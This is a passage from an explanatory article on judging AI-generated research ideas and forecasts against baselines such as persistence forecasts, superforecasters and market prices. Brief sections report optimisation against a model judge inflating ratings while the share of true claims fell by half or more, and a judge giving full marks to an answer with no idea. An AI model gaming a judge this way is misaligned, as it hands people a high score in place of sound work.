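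That matters because the researchers assumed, without rating every pair, that the generated ideas were less novel than the top human ones. To check this, they showed a computer science professor 30 pairs, mostly ones where their strongest judge had disagreed with the assumption. The professor chose the human idea every time. In the 2024 study the model's ideas seemed more novel, but they were compared with ordinary human ideas that most of the experts had thought of on the spot. The human ideas here came from the top tenth of papers at a leading conference.

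The usual remedies helped little. Cutting the judges' reasoning effort lowered their accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes raised it. Giving them related papers made some judges more accurate but could also mislead them. In one case, a judge rightly called an idea novel for combining two concepts, then dismissed it after seeing a separate paper on each concept. Two purpose-built novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

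Developers also use these judges to decide which of two idea generators is better. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared a stronger model's ideas with a weaker one's, changing only the judge's prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A reported gain in novelty could therefore come from the wording of that prompt.

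#### A preference for questions written by models

Some of the judges' errors are systematic. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, identified the research questions that 746 computer science papers had addressed, then had models write five questions from the same background literature. Model judges rated the generated questions as highly novel and tended to prefer them to the original ones, especially when comparing them side by side. Experts preferred the original questions and found many of the generated ones narrow or too closely tied to a single earlier paper.

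The judges' preference comes partly from the scoring method, which compared the best of five generated questions with one original. If all six were equally good and there were no ties, a generated question would rank first five times in six. The scoring method doesn't explain why the experts reached the opposite view.

Training a model specifically to score research ideas may produce a better judge. *IdeaReward* (2026) introduces such a model, which did better than 23 alternatives on a benchmark of 3,056 comparisons between ideas. The model's developers still see a lot of room for improvement.

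### Optimising ideas for the judge

A judge's mistakes do more damage when a system searches for ideas that the judge scores highly. *Debate as Reward* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to generate ideas, describes an example. When an answer contained no idea, the judge generated one while reasoning, compared it with the reference abstract, found a good match and gave the answer full marks.

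Measuring the effect on truth requires knowing which ideas are true. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) used two public tables of results from thousands of machine learning experiments, one covering the design of small neural networks and the other their training settings. Models proposed claims such as "this change to the network helps less when that connection is missing", and the researchers checked each claim against the tables.

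A judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated sets of ten claims for novelty and quality. Opus also acted as the optimiser, rewriting the generator's instructions over three rounds to raise the rating. Yang and Shi then tried the final instructions on three generators, with 24 new runs each:

| Experiments | Generator | True claims, original | True claims, optimised | Rating (out of 20), original | Rating, optimised |
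|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network design | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | not rated | not rated |
| Network design | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| Network design | GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| Training settings | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| Training settings | Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| Training settings | GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

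Every rating rose, but the share of true claims fell by about half or more. The optimised instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most likely to be true. In the network design table, 27.5% of all possible claims of one banned kind are true, compared with 6.7% of the more unusual claims that mostly replaced them.

The ban explains only part of the loss of accuracy. On training settings, 80% to 96% of the generators' unusual claims were true under the original instructions. Under the optimised instructions, only 35% to 43% were true, so the generators were also choosing worse claims of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra judged the same sets and also rated the optimised claims as more novel, but it gave them lower marks for quality. These results come from one set of instructions and one run of the optimiser, so other runs might do less damage.

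Yang and Shi also ran the optimiser with a different goal, counting only claims that were true according to the table and that a panel of other models had rated doubtful. One of two attempts produced a useful procedure, in which the generator drafts 30 claims and then, in a separate step, keeps the ten that best fit a rule: the generator should rate each claim at least 55% likely but predict that other models will rate it below 50%.

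With Sonnet on network design, this raised the share of true claims slightly, from 79% to 83%. It also added about 1.8 true claims per run beyond what the panel's estimates would predict. That gain disappeared when the researchers changed the second step to keep the ten most likely claims. Selecting for claims that others doubt did not reduce accuracy here.

The procedure has worked with only one generator on one table, and much of the gain comes from about ten recurring claims. Sonnet also doesn't seem to follow the rule as written. When Yang and Shi asked it separately how likely each claim was, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had dropped, so it isn't clear how the selection step finds the true ones.

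## Forecasts of no change, and why they are hard to beat

Forecasts are easier to check than research ideas because the outcome is usually known by a set date. They also have an obvious baseline, the persistence forecast, which predicts that the last observed value or the present state of affairs will continue. If it is 18°C today, the persistence forecast for tomorrow is 18°C. If a country is at peace this month, the forecast for next month is peace.

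Nobody would call that original. A forecaster who wants to say something new has to predict a change, and the skill score measures whether doing so was worthwhile:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

If persistence forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are off by 2 degrees on average and a forecaster's are off by 1.5, the forecaster's skill is 0.25. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1. Negative skill means the forecaster would have done better to repeat the last value.

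### How much room persistence leaves

Many series wander around a fixed average, with each value resembling the one before it. The simplest model of such a series, called first-order autoregressive, is

next value = r × current value + random shock

Values are measured from the long-run average, and r is the correlation between neighbouring values. The series is stationary, meaning its average and its variance, V, are constant over time.

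A persistence forecast sets the next value equal to the current one. Its mean squared error is the variance of the difference between the two, which is V + V − 2rV, or 2(1 − r)V, where V is the variance of the series and r is the correlation between consecutive values. The best forecast from past values is r times the current value, because its only error is the shock, the unpredictable part of the next value, which has variance (1 − r²)V. Always predicting the long-run average gives a mean squared error of V.

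| Correlation r | Error of persistence | Error of the long-run average | Smallest possible error | Highest possible skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 V | V | 1.00 V | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.60 V | V | 0.96 V | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 V | V | 0.75 V | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 V | V | 0.36 V | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 V | V | 0.19 V | 5% |

The last column follows from dividing the smallest possible error by the error of persistence, which gives (1 + r)/2. The highest possible skill is therefore (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.9, someone who knew the exact rule behind the series could reduce the squared error of persistence by only 5%. For series that jump around more, with r below 0.5, persistence does worse than forecasting the long-run average.

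A forecaster can easily lose that small margin. Random departures from the best forecast add their mean square to the error. The gap between persistence and the best forecast is (1 − r)²V, so at r = 0.9 a forecaster who typically departs from the best forecast by more than a tenth of a standard deviation does worse than someone who repeats the last value. If a forecaster who preferred bold forecasts moved each one up or down at random by half a standard deviation, the error would rise from 0.19V to 0.44V.

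These limits depend on how far ahead the forecast is and on what the forecaster knows. If a series has a daily correlation of 0.9, values a week apart have a correlation of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the long-run average is slightly better than persistence for a forecast seven days ahead. The limits apply only to forecasts made from the series itself. A forecaster who can see a cold front approaching knows something about tomorrow's shock and can do much better. They also don't apply to a series with a steady trend, such as the height of a growing child, where "no change" is plainly wrong.

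### Rare events

Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a coup this year. A forecast of 2% has an expected Brier score of

0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196

Forecasting a 20% chance of a coup has an expected score of 0.052, more than two and a half times as bad as the correct forecast of 2%. A forecast of 0% scores 0.02, which is hardly worse than the correct one. Under the logarithmic score, however, a 0% forecast has an unlimited penalty if the coup happens, so even someone who expects no change should give a coup a small probability.

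If the coup happens, the forecaster who said 20% scores 0.64 and the one who said 2% scores 0.96, where lower is better. The bolder forecaster will look wise, but saying 20% for many such countries leads to a worse average score.

Bold forecasts improve accuracy when they are made for the right cases. Suppose that 5 of 100 countries have a 30% chance of a coup and the other 95 have about 0.5%, which averages 2%. A forecaster who can tell them apart has an expected Brier score of 0.0155 (lower is better), about 21% better than someone who says 2% for every country. A forecaster who uses the same mix of probabilities, and so departs from the base rate just as often and as far, but assigns the 30% forecasts to five countries at random scores 0.0237, about 21% worse than the 2% forecast.

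### Exchange rates, share prices and wars

The classic example is a 1983 study in which the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared leading exchange-rate models with a random walk, under which the best forecast of a future rate is the current one. The models failed to beat the random walk at horizons of up to a year, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of variables such as interest rates. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for economists' use of no change as a standard benchmark.

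Language models also struggle to beat a no-change forecast of market prices. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict the share prices of 30 large companies. Three days ahead, the last price was off by 2.54% on average, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5 with recent news, was off by 2.61%. Seven days ahead, the errors were 3.62% for the last price and 3.75% for the best model. These margins are small, but the last price was also the most accurate forecast for commodities at both horizons.

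The usual explanation is that traders have already acted on public information, so the price will change mainly in response to news that nobody has yet. The study also reports a figure labelled DLV, which appears to be the average distance between a forecast and the last price. When the five models saw only past share prices, those with a larger DLV always had a larger three-day error. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest of both, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest.

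Predicting the direction of a price was more promising, at least for shares that a model rated as predictable. Tan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the predictability of each large company's shares from 1 to 5, then predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same the next day. When given news, the model was right 35% of the time on the shares it rated least predictable and 52% on those it rated most predictable. Without news, its ratings had no such relation to its accuracy. The model could therefore identify, to some extent, when it had a reason to expect a change.

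War is a harder case, because a forecast of no change can score well and still be useless. VIEWS, a project that forecasts armed conflict, ran a competition to predict *changes* in the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model that always predicted no change beat most of the entries on common accuracy measures. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places.

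Forecasts of no change are hard to beat largely because most monthly death counts are zero. This is true of 87% of the entries for whole countries and 99% of those for small squares of territory. Someone who always predicts zero deaths in a peaceful place will nearly always be right, but will never warn anyone that a war is about to start there.

Hegre and colleagues concluded that forecasters should not have been asked for a single number. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently. The next competition therefore asked for a full range of possible death tolls with their probabilities. In that format, a forecaster who thinks peace will probably continue can still depart sharply from the usual view, for example by raising the estimated chance of a massacre from 0.1% to 3%, which could save lives.

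### Predicting how a training run will go

The most detailed recent test of language models against persistence uses the training of other language models. None of the studies in the rest of this section used instructions or rewards that encouraged originality, so they don't measure the effect of novelty pressure. They show how much accuracy is lost when forecasters predict changes that the evidence doesn't support, whatever their reason.

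Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs for a benchmark called Tea Leaves. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's progress curve, along with the run's settings, a description and some of the code, and predicts eight later points. For each run, the benchmark divides the forecaster's average error by the error of repeating the last value seen. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. If a forecaster's error is 0.3 times that of repeating the last value on one run and 1.2 times on another, the geometric mean is √(0.3 × 1.2) = 0.6, and the skill score is 0.4.

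The study compared 11 language models with several statistical methods. Some of these methods, called curve fitters, use only the numbers so far and no description of the experiment.

| What the forecaster predicts | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mostly rewards, in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
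| Runs by the wider community | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Progress of a single research agent | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.08 |

A skill of 0.66 is far above the 5% limit in the earlier example because loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, normally falls along a smooth curve during training. Repeating the last value means predicting that learning will stop with 80% of the training still to come. The obvious forecast is that loss will keep falling, and the curve fitter does nearly as well as the best language models.

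Rewards in reinforcement learning are much noisier, so a forecast that repeats the last value is harder to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but had a skill of −0.15 on reinforcement learning runs. Community runs often have sparse records, and every method lost most of its skill on them.

#### When a change was worth predicting

Language models forecast best when they had specific information that the curve didn't yet show. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, and in half of them a code change froze part of the network shortly after the 20% mark. They then described pairs of runs to language models and asked which run in each pair would end with the lower loss. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right on all 36 pairs that differed in the code change, while picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right on only 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that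 the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of three similar earlier runs also reduced its error on loss curves, by 39%. More effort without better information made little difference. When the models worked as agents, with a sandbox for running code and a search tool, their skill changed by at most 0.11, and sometimes it fell.

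But a relevant-looking fact can also make a forecast much worse. On one group of fine-tuning runs, Claude Opus 5's forecasts had a skill of 0.57 when it was given only the curve and 0.01 when it was given the full description, which included the number of times the model being fine-tuned would go through its training data. With the description, Claude Opus 5's explanations mostly mentioned memorisation or overfitting, and it typically predicted a fall in loss 2.7 times as large as the actual fall.

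In one of these runs, the loss was 0.625 at the cutoff and 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone but 0.210 with the description, an error more than three times that of repeating the last value. Given the same description, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 0.529. Repeated data do tend to lower training loss, but Claude Opus 5 seems to have used this principle to justify far too large a change. The researchers didn't test this explanation by removing the number from the description.

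#### Gains that never came

The study also looked at research agents, AI systems that repeatedly edit a solution, score it and keep the best version. An agent's progress curve plots its best score so far, so it has long flat stretches and occasional jumps. Forecasters saw the first 5% to 20% of a run and predicted the rest.

Across 47 tasks from eight collections of runs, neither the language models nor the curve fitter did better than a forecast that repeats the last value. The negative scores in the table are all within the margin of error of zero. More context didn't help either. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full task description raised its error by 27%, and it did about as well with the settings of a run on a different task as with the true ones.

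Zhao and colleagues then examined just over 100 cases in which the agent's best score never moved again. Given only the curve, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a noticeable gain in 81% of its answers, Claude Opus 5 in 85%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 68%. The curve fitter predicted one in only 25%.

The rate of false gains alone doesn't prove that the models were too optimistic, because the researchers picked the cases by how they turned out. A good forecaster who gave every agent a 60% chance of improving would reasonably predict a gain each time and be wrong on every flat run. The comparison with the curve fitter is better evidence. The curve fitter predicted far fewer false gains and had about the same skill on the runs that did improve, so the language models' extra predictions of progress seem to have brought no benefit.

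The skill totals also leave out these flat runs. Repeating the last value has zero error on them, so computing the ratio of errors would mean dividing by zero. The language models therefore look better in the table than they would under a score that counted every run.

When the models were given all the runs on a task together, their skill at predicting the typical final score rose to about 0.33, though a simple statistical baseline did equally well. The models were better than the baselines at ranking tasks by how much improvement remained, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 compared with 0.54 for the best baseline. Many attempts at a task make it easier to estimate the chance of a breakthrough, even though whether a particular agent has one is largely luck.

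### Recent data can be worth too much or too little

Persistence uses only the latest observation, which often works better than averaging all past observations. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested this on benchmark scores in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. Their 12 datasets contain dated questions, so they could score each of 19 open models on the questions from each month or year. They then predicted the next period's score from the earlier ones.

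Using only the latest year reduced the error by about a third compared with averaging all past years, and using only the latest month reduced it by about a fifth compared with averaging all past months. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the reduction was 45.1%. The kinds of questions change over time, so old scores come from a different test than the current one.

But persistence wasn't the best method for monthly scores, since every time-series method the researchers tried improved on it. One of these, simple exponential smoothing, uses

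new forecast = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous forecast

With α = 1, this is persistence. With α = 0.5, the latest month gets half the weight, the month before it a quarter, and so on. Averaging probably helps because one month's score depends partly on which questions happened to come up, and combining the last few months cancels some of that luck.

Language models can also give recent data too much weight. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated an experiment previously run on human forecasters, this time using the open model Qwen3-32B. The model saw 40 values of an autoregressive series and predicted the next two. It then saw one more value and predicted again, so it forecast most values twice. The researchers compared each revision with the error that remained. If the model had used the new value properly, the size of the revision would not have helped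 predict that error.

Instead, upward revisions went too far at every level of correlation. When neighbouring values had no correlation and the model raised its forecast by 10 points, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by 4.6 points on average. The best forecast in that case never changes, because the latest value carries no information about the next. With a correlation of 1, where repeating the last value is the best possible forecast, the shortfall was 2.6 points. People in the original experiment showed the same pattern. Noise in the model's forecasts could explain some of the effect, since a forecast that is too high by chance produces both an upward revision and a shortfall.

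Telling the model to act as a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference. A warning that described the bias reduced the shortfall from 2.6 to 1.5 points at a correlation of 1, but only from 4.6 to 4.4 at a correlation of 0. After further training on about 30,000 correct forecasts, the model no longer overreacted by a statistically significant amount.

The result was similar for real shares. If a company's return was 10 percentage points higher in the latest month, the model predicted a return about 3.9 points higher for the next month. After training on actual returns from earlier years, it predicted a return 1.2 points lower, because shares with high returns in one month had tended to do worse in the next.

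The shares example shows that "no change" can mean two different things. If a share rose 10% last month, assuming that the price stays the same gives a forecast return of zero, while assuming that the return stays the same gives another 10%. A model that predicts a further rise departs from the first forecast but moves towards the second. Anyone who uses no change as a baseline therefore has to say which quantity is supposed to stay the same.

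Larger models may overreact less. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran a version of the same experiment that showed the models graphs. Smaller models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, treated the series as more persistent than it was, while larger models from the same families came close to its true persistence. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and Qwen3-32B is also well behind the current frontier.

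### Too much attachment to the status quo

Models also predict no change too often. Huang and colleagues tested 13 language models on 32 prediction tasks from American household surveys, such as what a family will spend or whether a worker will lose a job. In one task, the models predicted whether an unemployed person would still be unemployed the next month. About half were still unemployed, but three leading models predicted that 94% to 100% would be. GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer for every person on five of the nine tasks with fixed categories.

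This is a serious bias if someone adds up the answers to simulate an economy, because almost nobody in the simulation would find work, but the individual answers aren't necessarily wrong. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of staying unemployed, a 30% chance of finding a job and a 20% chance of giving up the search. The best single guess for each person is "still unemployed", which is right half the time. A forecaster who varied the guesses to match the real proportions would be right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Asking for probabilities solves this, because the forecast can then include the 30% chance of a job without predicting that the person will find one.

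In the same study, the models expected too much change on other questions. When people estimated the probability of outcomes such as different inflation rates, 27% of their answers were identical to those they gave in the previous survey. The models predicted fewer repeats, and none beat the no-change baseline on these questions. The models also overestimated how strongly people react to events. The median household said it would spend or give away 5% of a permanent 10% rise in income, while the three leading models predicted 30% to 40%.

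Most models still beat a forecast of no change on the questions with numerical answers or fixed categories. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, reduced the error on numerical answers by 12.2% compared with that forecast. A conventional statistical model trained separately on each task reduced it by 19%, so the language models missed some predictable change.

Tan and colleagues' *LEAF* gives a clearer example of excessive caution. Models had to predict the change in a medium-sized company's share price over three or six months by choosing one of five categories, from a fall of more than 15% to a rise of more than 15%. Those two extreme categories made up 73% of the outcomes, but Claude Opus 4.6 chose them in fewer than 1% of its answers, even when it was given news. Its accuracy at six months was 5.6%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

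The companies were unusually volatile over the period, which the models could only partly have predicted, and this may explain some of their errors. The models also seem to have chosen the category that contained their best estimate of the price, rather than the most likely category. If a share has a 40% chance of a large rise and a 30% chance of a large fall, its expected change may be close to zero, but the chance of a small change is at most 30%. "About the same" is then a poor choice of category, even though it is a sensible forecast of the price. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, was right 38% of the time on the same six-month task, so models can get better at this.

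## Disagreeing with a crowd's forecast

A persistence forecast uses only the latest value. A crowd's forecast can also draw on everything else its members know, so it is usually harder to beat. It may be the median of many people's estimates, or it may come from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and a price of 35 cents implies a chance of roughly 35%. If the crowd's forecast is the reference answer, a system can be novel only by disagreeing with it.

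### Why crowds forecast well

Averaging forecasts removes some errors. Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores.

Markets also pay people to correct mistakes. Someone with good evidence that an event has a 50% chance will see a 35-cent contract as a bargain, and buying it pushes the price up. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) traces this idea to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices pool knowledge scattered among many people. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research in which markets often matched or beat polls on the same questions.

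Prices can't reflect all information, though. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that if prices did, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would pay to gather it. Some mispricing must therefore remain for informed traders to find.

A bigger crowd isn't always better, either. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, where zero is a draw, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

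Even when a crowd is wrong, a forecaster who disagrees with it can do worse. In the earlier example, a crowd gives a 35% chance of an interest rate cut and a model gives 60%. The model has the better expected Brier score only if the true probability is above 47.5%, halfway between the two. If the true probability is 40%, the crowd's forecast is too low, but the model's expected score is still worse.

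The model moved in the right direction from the crowd's forecast but went too far, so its error adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected score, while the crowd's error adds only 0.05² = 0.0025.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The main public test of AI systems against skilled human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Half, such as whether there will be more riots in the Philippines than usual, come from data series. The other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are called market questions. Because all the questions are about the future, no model can have seen the answers in training.

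In July 2024, Karger, Chen and colleagues ran a nine-day experiment with 39 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments (*ForecastBench*, 2024). The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best model. That model was given the crowd's forecasts on market questions, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

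The leaderboard now adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index:

Brier Index = (1 − √adjusted Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for an ordinary human forecast.

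In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are compatible with equal accuracy, but a system slightly less accurate than superforecasters could also produce them.

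The institute acknowledges that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects more strongly to this fixed baseline and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone. But Karger and colleagues describe a stage, starting about halfway through, in which the superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Good Judgment also has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasting services.

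The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) was still citing the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November. The Metaculus contest is a more recent comparison, with people and bots forecasting in the same season. The professionals led the ten best bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that was far from significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

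### The score for repeating the price

Matching superforecasters is different from beating the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters on its main leaderboard the crowd's latest price for each market question, so they could get a good score by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) uses the benchmark's public data and code to calculate how good that score would be.

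| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.93 |
| Repeating the later price used for scoring | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models made much better forecasts when given the market price than without it, but departing from that price made their forecasts worse on average. The models had no search tools or other help, so they had little information that traders lacked.

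Dominus also tested 527 entries separately. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. Two scored significantly better before a correction for running so many tests, and none did after it. An entry with no real advantage has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. About 90 entries might plausibly have been level with the market, so luck alone would produce about two apparent winners.

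Those two were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Cassi's average Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that both should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is weaker for Cassi, since the institute singled it out for doing well on largely the same data. The superforecasters were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. Their result also avoids the problem of the old baseline, because they and the market forecast the same questions at the same time, but it rests on only 57 questions.

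#### Two prices

The price that forecasters see is about ten days older than the one ForecastBench uses for scoring. On the 3,175 questions for which both prices are known, those ten days of news and trading improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.084 to 0.077.

The post opens by describing the 442 entries as worse than "the price they were handed", but it tests them against a later price. An entry that exactly copied the price it was handed would also tend to fail that test. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better than repeating the price they were handed, which is an easier standard to beat.

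The index can also change when forecasts stay the same, so a lower index in a later month doesn't mean that a forecaster got worse. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the whole pool of questions, which sets the index's scale, had become harder.

#### Resemblance and copying

Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and they concluded that it was copying the prices. They also point out that this was a poor way to copy, since a model could look up the current price instead.

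For other systems, a close match is weaker evidence. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But about half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the market price implies a 1% chance that a country will leave the United Nations this month, a careful forecaster working alone will probably give much the same answer.

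A forecast that closely matches the later price is also ambiguous. The system may have started from the older price in its prompt, looked up a live one or reached a similar view from the same news. Outside developers don't publish their prompts, so the forecasts alone don't show which happened. People used the prices too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

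### When disagreement adds information

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still improve on it. Suppose the crowd's forecasts miss the true probability by 10 points on a typical question and a model's miss by 20, with independent errors. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04. A blend with 80% of the weight on the crowd and 20% on the model has an expected squared error of

0.8² × 0.01 + 0.2² × 0.04 = 0.008

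The blend is 20% better than the crowd alone. If the model had copied the crowd, blending them would have gained nothing.

There is some evidence of this in real systems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. According to Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, the system was less accurate than heavily traded markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price beat the price alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining model forecasts with prices helped in markets on which words people will say. The models were better calibrated when they treated the price as a baseline to evaluate, especially when it showed that traders were uncertain.

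A company preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reports a more pessimistic result. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, frontier models added almost no information to the market price, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round with human forecasters. Both findings can be right, since a system with good search tools may have information that a model answering from a prompt does not.

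Disagreeing with a market can also mean predicting less change than the market does. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters barely changed their forecast, because the Fed hadn't signalled that it would stop, and that they were right. Their forecast differed from the market's but was close to a forecast of no change.

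Good Judgment's other example shows that a correct disagreement may improve a forecaster's score very little. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, its superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Their Brier score was only 0.0064 better than that of a market at 92%. If the Fed had not cut rates, they would have scored 1, worse than the market's 0.85.

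Sometimes the whole crowd makes the same mistake. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His examples include the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. One such miss would prove little, since 5% events do happen, but a run of misses in the same direction is a better reason to depart from the crowd's next forecast on that subject.

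### Why betting on "nothing" can lose money

A forecaster can be right most of the time without having any advantage over the market. In April 2026 the artist and software engineer Sterling Crispin released a trading bot called Nothing Ever Happens for the prediction market Polymarket. It buys only "No", betting that events won't occur. Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* confirms that 73.3% of Polymarket's resolved markets ended in "No", the statistic behind the bot. The article also reports that the bot loses money, but doesn't say how much.

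A contract's expected profit is its chance of paying out minus its price. If "No" costs 75 cents and wins 73.3% of the time, the buyer loses 1.7 cents per contract on average. Crispin recognised this and set the bot to pay at most 65 cents.

But a price limit also changes which markets the bot enters. Suppose "No" costs 95 cents in 60 markets and 40 cents in another 40, and the prices are accurate. "No" then wins in 57 of the first group and 16 of the second, or 73% overall. A bot that pays at most 65 cents buys only in the second group, where it wins 40% of the time and breaks even before fees. It can profit only if "No" wins in the markets it enters more often than the price implies. "No" may be underpriced in new markets that few people have traded in, and Crispin says the bot looks for these markets.

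Someone who buys "No" at 65 cents is claiming that the crowd is wrong, even though "nothing will happen" sounds like the least original forecast. The overall rate of 73% doesn't justify that claim, because traders know that rate and also know what each question is about.

### Contests that reward standing apart

Forecasters who want the best expected Brier score have a reason to report what they believe. But many contests pay only the people at the top, so forecasters aim to rank highly instead. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, explain that a forecaster may then prefer to predict a surprising scenario, because if the most likely outcome occurs, everyone else will have predicted it too.

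Suppose ten people forecast the same event, and all of them know it has a 70% chance of happening. The person with the best Brier score wins the whole prize, and people who tie for best split it equally.

1. If everyone honestly says 70%, each has a 10% chance of the prize, counting an equal share as an equal chance.
2. If one person says 71% instead, that person wins outright whenever the event happens, which is a 70% chance.
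3. The others respond by going higher, until all ten say 100%. They now tie whatever happens, so each is back to a 10% chance.
4. Someone who switches to 0% wins outright whenever the event doesn't happen, a 30% chance.

The switching stops when seven people say 100% and three say 0%. Each again has a 10% chance of winning, and anyone who changes sides lowers that chance. An honest forecast of 70% can no longer win, because someone will always be closer to the outcome. Yet the honest forecast has the best expected Brier score, 0.21, compared with 0.30 for saying 100% and 0.70 for saying 0%.

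The average of the ten forecasts is still 70%, so the crowd's forecast remains accurate even though every individual forecast is misleading. Anyone who took the winner's confidence at face value would draw the wrong conclusion.

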